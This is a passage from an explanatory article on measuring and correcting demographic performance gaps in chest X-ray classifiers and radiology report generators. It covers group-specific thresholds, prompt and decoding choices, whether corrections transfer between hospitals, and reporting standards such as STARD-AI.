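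In *FairREAD*, Gao, Hao and Zhou (2024) used the rule behind the third row, which sets each group's threshold where sensitivity is closest to the share of healthy patients correctly cleared. They applied it to eight groups of Stanford patients, defined by sex, race (White or non-White) and age (under 60, or 60 and older). The rest of their method does involve retraining. It removes demographic information from the image features and then feeds the patient's recorded race, sex and age back in.

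To test the threshold step alone, they kept the trained model fixed and compared four rules for setting the threshold. They measured the equalised-odds gap, which is the largest difference between any two groups in either error rate, and averaged it over four findings. The gap was 12.9 points with their rule, 15.5 with a rule that maximises the geometric mean of sensitivity and the share of healthy patients cleared, 17.6 with Youden's J, and 37.7 with a plain threshold of 0.5.

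The comparison with 0.5 overstates the new rule's benefit, because at that threshold the model called almost every image negative. A hospital would want to know how much a separate threshold for each group improves on one well-chosen threshold for everyone. This is unclear because the paper doesn't specify whether the other rules also used a separate threshold for each group. In the invented example above, Youden's J would pick the same thresholds as Gao's rule, so some of the difference between the two may be noise.

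Gao and colleagues also set a separate threshold for each group in their baseline, an ordinary classifier. The table shows the equalised-odds gaps in percentage points on Stanford images and then, without retraining, on images from Boston.

| Finding | Ordinary classifier, Stanford | FairREAD, Stanford | Ordinary classifier, Boston | FairREAD, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 17.6 | 11.3 | 47.1 | 37.8 |
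| Pleural effusion | 7.9 | 7.7 | 30.4 | 16.6 |
| Pneumonia | 19.7 | 14.6 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Fracture | 22.0 | 18.1 | Not tested | Not tested |

Group thresholds alone therefore left sizeable gaps even at Stanford. These figures probably overstate what a hospital would see, because each is the largest difference among eight groups. The researchers had also deliberately made the problem harder by removing images so that each finding was 10 to 16 points more common in some groups than in others.

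FairREAD's gap for effusion more than doubled in Boston, although the model ranked images slightly better overall there, with an AUROC of 0.911 compared with 0.901 at Stanford. Thresholds that no longer fitted the patients are a likely cause, but they can't be the only one. AUROC doesn't depend on thresholds, and the AUROC gap between groups also widened, from 0.038 to 0.085.

### For and against thresholds by recorded race

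The main argument for race-specific thresholds is that a shared threshold also treats groups differently. Among Boston patients under 40, for example, the typical classifier missed more findings in Hispanic patients than in White patients, apparently because it gave Hispanic patients lower scores. Lowering the threshold for Hispanic patients would bring the classifier's sensitivity and false positive rate for them close to those for White patients.

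However, with separate thresholds for each group, two patients with identical X-rays could get different results because of one field in their records. That field is often empty or inconsistent, and patients without a usable entry would have no threshold of their own. Broad categories also hide differences. In an example from *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Evaluation of AI Algorithmic Biases in Radiology* (2025) by Yi, Bachina and colleagues, which RSNA reproduces, underdiagnosis rates often varied more within a broad racial group than between groups. One threshold for all Asian patients could help Korean patients and harm Indian patients, or the reverse.

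Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* that race may affect disease only indirectly, for example through income, and that this link can change with place and time. They think the people who deploy a model should decide whether it may use race as a proxy for such causes.

A hospital should probably try setting thresholds by view and age first, because both affect how the image looks. Race-specific thresholds are easier to defend if a gap remains afterwards and the hospital has enough patients to set them. If a threshold finds 40 of the 50 effusions in a small group, its true sensitivity could easily be anywhere from 69% to 91%, so the correction could create a larger gap than the one it was meant to close.

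None of this applies directly to a report generator, which writes a finding or leaves it out without giving a score. To correct a gap in such a model, a hospital has to change the prompt or the choice of words.

### What a prompt can change

The quiz study by Horiuchi and colleagues found no significant demographic differences when the prompt told models to think step by step, though chance could explain that result. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring racial groups can be calculated from the published accuracies for each combination of model, sex and input type. This gap averaged 1.9 points with the basic prompt, 1.6 with the self-consistency prompt and 1.5 with the step-by-step prompt.

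Step-by-step prompting therefore accounts for a reduction of at most 0.4 points, and it did hardly better than self-consistency. It didn't lower overall accuracy, so it is harmless to try, but it may add little to models such as GPT-5, which already reason before they answer.

Evidence from other tasks looks more favourable. Omar and colleagues reviewed 24 studies of language models, seven of which tested a remedy, and counted six of those seven as successful. Four of the seven changed the prompt and three used algorithms to remove bias. But none dealt with radiology reports; they covered tasks such as inventing patient cases, predicting emotions and processing legal text. The result listed for one of the four prompt studies is a possible age bias in urgent-care advice, not a correction.

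The most obvious change is to delete race and sex from the prompt. The different versions of a case then become identical, so those words can't affect the answers. Whether the answers get better or worse still needs testing. Horiuchi and colleagues had no version without demographics. The dental audit had two such versions but didn't score accuracy. In Vohra's test with no image attached, GPT-5.4 invented a disease far less often when the prompt didn't describe the patient. This is good evidence that deletion can prevent one kind of error, but it doesn't show what happens when the model has an image to read.

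Deleting age would often do harm, since doctors need it to weigh one diagnosis against another. Sex matters for some diseases too. Race is the safest of the three to leave out, particularly when the task is to simplify or shorten a finished report. But the X-ray still contains information about race, so leaving it out won't remove a gap that comes from the image.

Adding demographic words is not a reliable remedy either, since in the CheXzero audit it narrowed some gaps but not others.

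### Why no decoding rule is best on every measure

In the tests by Parikh and colleagues, always choosing the most probable word removed terms that radiologists used mainly for one sex. Random sampling restored many of those terms but also created new associations. A simple calculation shows why such a trade-off is hard to avoid.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have had a mastectomy. At the point in each report where the model could mention a mastectomy, it gives the mention a probability of 30% for those 10 patients and 2% for the other 990.

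| Decoding rule | Correct mentions, out of 10 | False mentions, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable choice | 0 | 0 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.7 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| Sampling, temperature 1.0 | 3.0 | 19.8 |

These figures are averages over many runs. The first rule produces no false mentions of a mastectomy, but it omits all ten real ones, and nearly all of the affected patients are women. Sampling at a temperature of 1.0 recovers three of the ten but adds about 20 false mentions, some of them in men. The best row depends on how much worse it is to report an operation that never happened than to omit one that did, and the answer would be different for a collapsed lung.

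Sampling at a still higher temperature would recover more of the ten mastectomies, but it would also invent many more. Mentioning a mastectomy whenever its probability was above 10% would find all ten in this example and invent none, but the usual decoding rules have no separate cut-off for each finding. A hospital would need access to the model's probabilities and a set of labelled cases to set one, and real probabilities would probably not separate the two groups of patients so neatly. Sampling can also produce a different draft from the same X-ray each time, so an auditor has to generate several drafts for each patient to separate a demographic gap from ordinary variation.

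### Repeating the audit on new patients

A correction nearly always looks good on the patients used to choose it. If a hospital sets two thresholds so that the model finds 40 of 50 effusions in each group, the sensitivity gap among those 100 patients is zero, but it may not be zero among the next 100. Gao and colleagues even set their thresholds on the images used to train the model, and a model usually separates sick from healthy patients better on those images than on new ones. The first check is therefore to repeat the audit on patients whose data were not used to train the model or choose the correction.

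The second check is to test the corrected model at another hospital. The 2024 study by Yang and colleagues is the largest test of whether corrections hold at a new hospital, though it tested classifiers, not report generators. They trained 3,456 image classifiers on the Boston data, varying the finding, the demographic attribute, the settings and the training method. Besides ordinary training, the methods included resampling, group DRO and two adversarial techniques that remove demographic information from the model's features.

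The corrections worked on new images from Boston. For an enlarged heart, the rate of missed findings in uncorrected models differed by about 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40. Some corrected models closed this gap with a similar AUROC.

The researchers then ran the models on five other collections to see whether those with the smallest gaps in Boston still had the smallest gaps. For effusion and age, the correlation between the gaps in Boston and those in the new data was 0.98. For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps on the new data. Of 16 combinations of finding and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive correlation below 0.5. Overall accuracy carried over much more reliably.

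Corrections thus failed to transfer well in about half of the combinations, so a second audit is necessary, though correcting a model can still be useful. The results on race are more limited because only one of the five new collections, Stanford's, recorded it. The researchers chose a new overall threshold for each dataset, so an outdated one can't explain the failures.

In one of their examples, a "no finding" model trained at Stanford wrongly cleared women and men at almost the same rate there. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, opening a gap of 3.2 points. An audit that reported only the gap would miss that the results got worse for both groups.

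Yang and colleagues also looked for a way to choose a model before seeing data from the new hospital. Models chosen because their features contained the least information about patients' demographics had smaller gaps elsewhere than models chosen for having the smallest gap in Boston. The reported *P* value of 10⁻⁹⁴ is far too small to come from the 42 settings tested, and was probably calculated from 1,000 random resamples of the results. The finding is a useful hint for developers, but it can't replace an audit at the new hospital.

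The corrections also had drawbacks. For "no finding", models with smaller gaps in error rates had lower F1 scores and larger gaps in calibration, which measures whether a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance. If a hospital shows doctors the score rather than only a yes or no, the corrected model could mislead them about one group.

Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead authors, told MIT that hospitals with enough data should train models on their own patients. Few hospitals could do that for a report generator. There is also much less evidence on corrected report generators, but their results vary between datasets too. FairLLaVA narrowed the age gap clearly on the Boston data but only slightly on PadChest.

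The third check comes after every model update. A new version may score on a different scale, which makes old thresholds meaningless, or respond differently to the same prompt. Auditors therefore need to record which version they tested. Horiuchi and colleagues gave dated versions of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only the general name of Gemini 2.5 Flash, so others can't be sure of repeating the Gemini test on the same version.

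Yang and colleagues recommend monitoring each group's results continuously once a model is in use, but collecting enough cases from small groups can take years. A hospital that sees ten Hispanic patients with an effusion each month would need four years to collect the 490 or so required to measure a gap in sensitivity to within 5 points, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model. Hospitals using the same version could collect enough cases sooner by pooling their results, provided they also compare groups within each hospital.

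### What researchers and makers disclose

A hospital can plan these checks better if the developer has already published results for each group. The main reporting standard for such studies is STARD-AI, a checklist for research on how accurately AI systems diagnose disease. More than 240 people helped to develop it, and it adds or modifies 18 items compared with the 2015 version for diagnostic tests in general (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*).

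Several items in the STARD-AI checklist would help an auditor. Under these items, researchers should explain how they chose their cut-offs and whether they did so in advance. They should also describe the patients in the training, validation and test sets, and explain how any outside test data differ from these. But the fairness item covers bias assessments only "if undertaken", so a study that never compared patient groups can still follow the checklist in full.

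Following STARD-AI doesn't guarantee a sound analysis. Horiuchi and colleagues used it and still drew a conclusion about bias from 288 uncorrected comparisons.

The guidance by Yi and colleagues is more specific about demographic gaps. According to RSNA, they want datasets to include at least age, sex or gender, race, and ethnicity. They also want researchers and companies to document the thresholds at which they measured performance, because a different threshold can produce a different gap. They don't recommend one fairness measure for all cases, and Yi says the field has not agreed on how large a gap must be to count as clinically significant. Without that agreement, a company can publish a gap and describe it as small.

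Their article also describes a way to estimate gaps when a hospital has no demographic records. A model predicts each patient's group from the image, and statistical methods then calculate the largest the gap could be. This could help with older collections, though it requires software that guesses patients' race.

Makers of approved products have disclosed little. Omar and colleagues cite a survey of FDA-approved AI decision-support tools in which none had been evaluated for fairness across patient groups. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device the agency had cleared by December 5, 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been studied for outcomes such as death or readmission. Most of the studies were observational, with small, uniform patient groups and limited subgroup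 analyses.

Lunde's figures cover all medical AI, not only radiology, and companies may have run subgroup tests that they never published. But they had little incentive to publish them. According to Yang and colleagues, the FDA in 2024 did not require tests on outside data and relied on the developer's own assessment.

Full compliance with STARD-AI would still leave gaps in the record for report generators, because its item on cut-offs has no obvious counterpart in free text. A useful disclosure would give the model version, the prompt, the decoding rule, and the share of important findings that drafts omit or invent in each patient group. The checklist also includes an item on whether the system stores its outputs for others to examine. This matters more for report generators than for classifiers, because once the software overwrites a draft with the radiologist's corrected version, nobody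 can count what the model left out.
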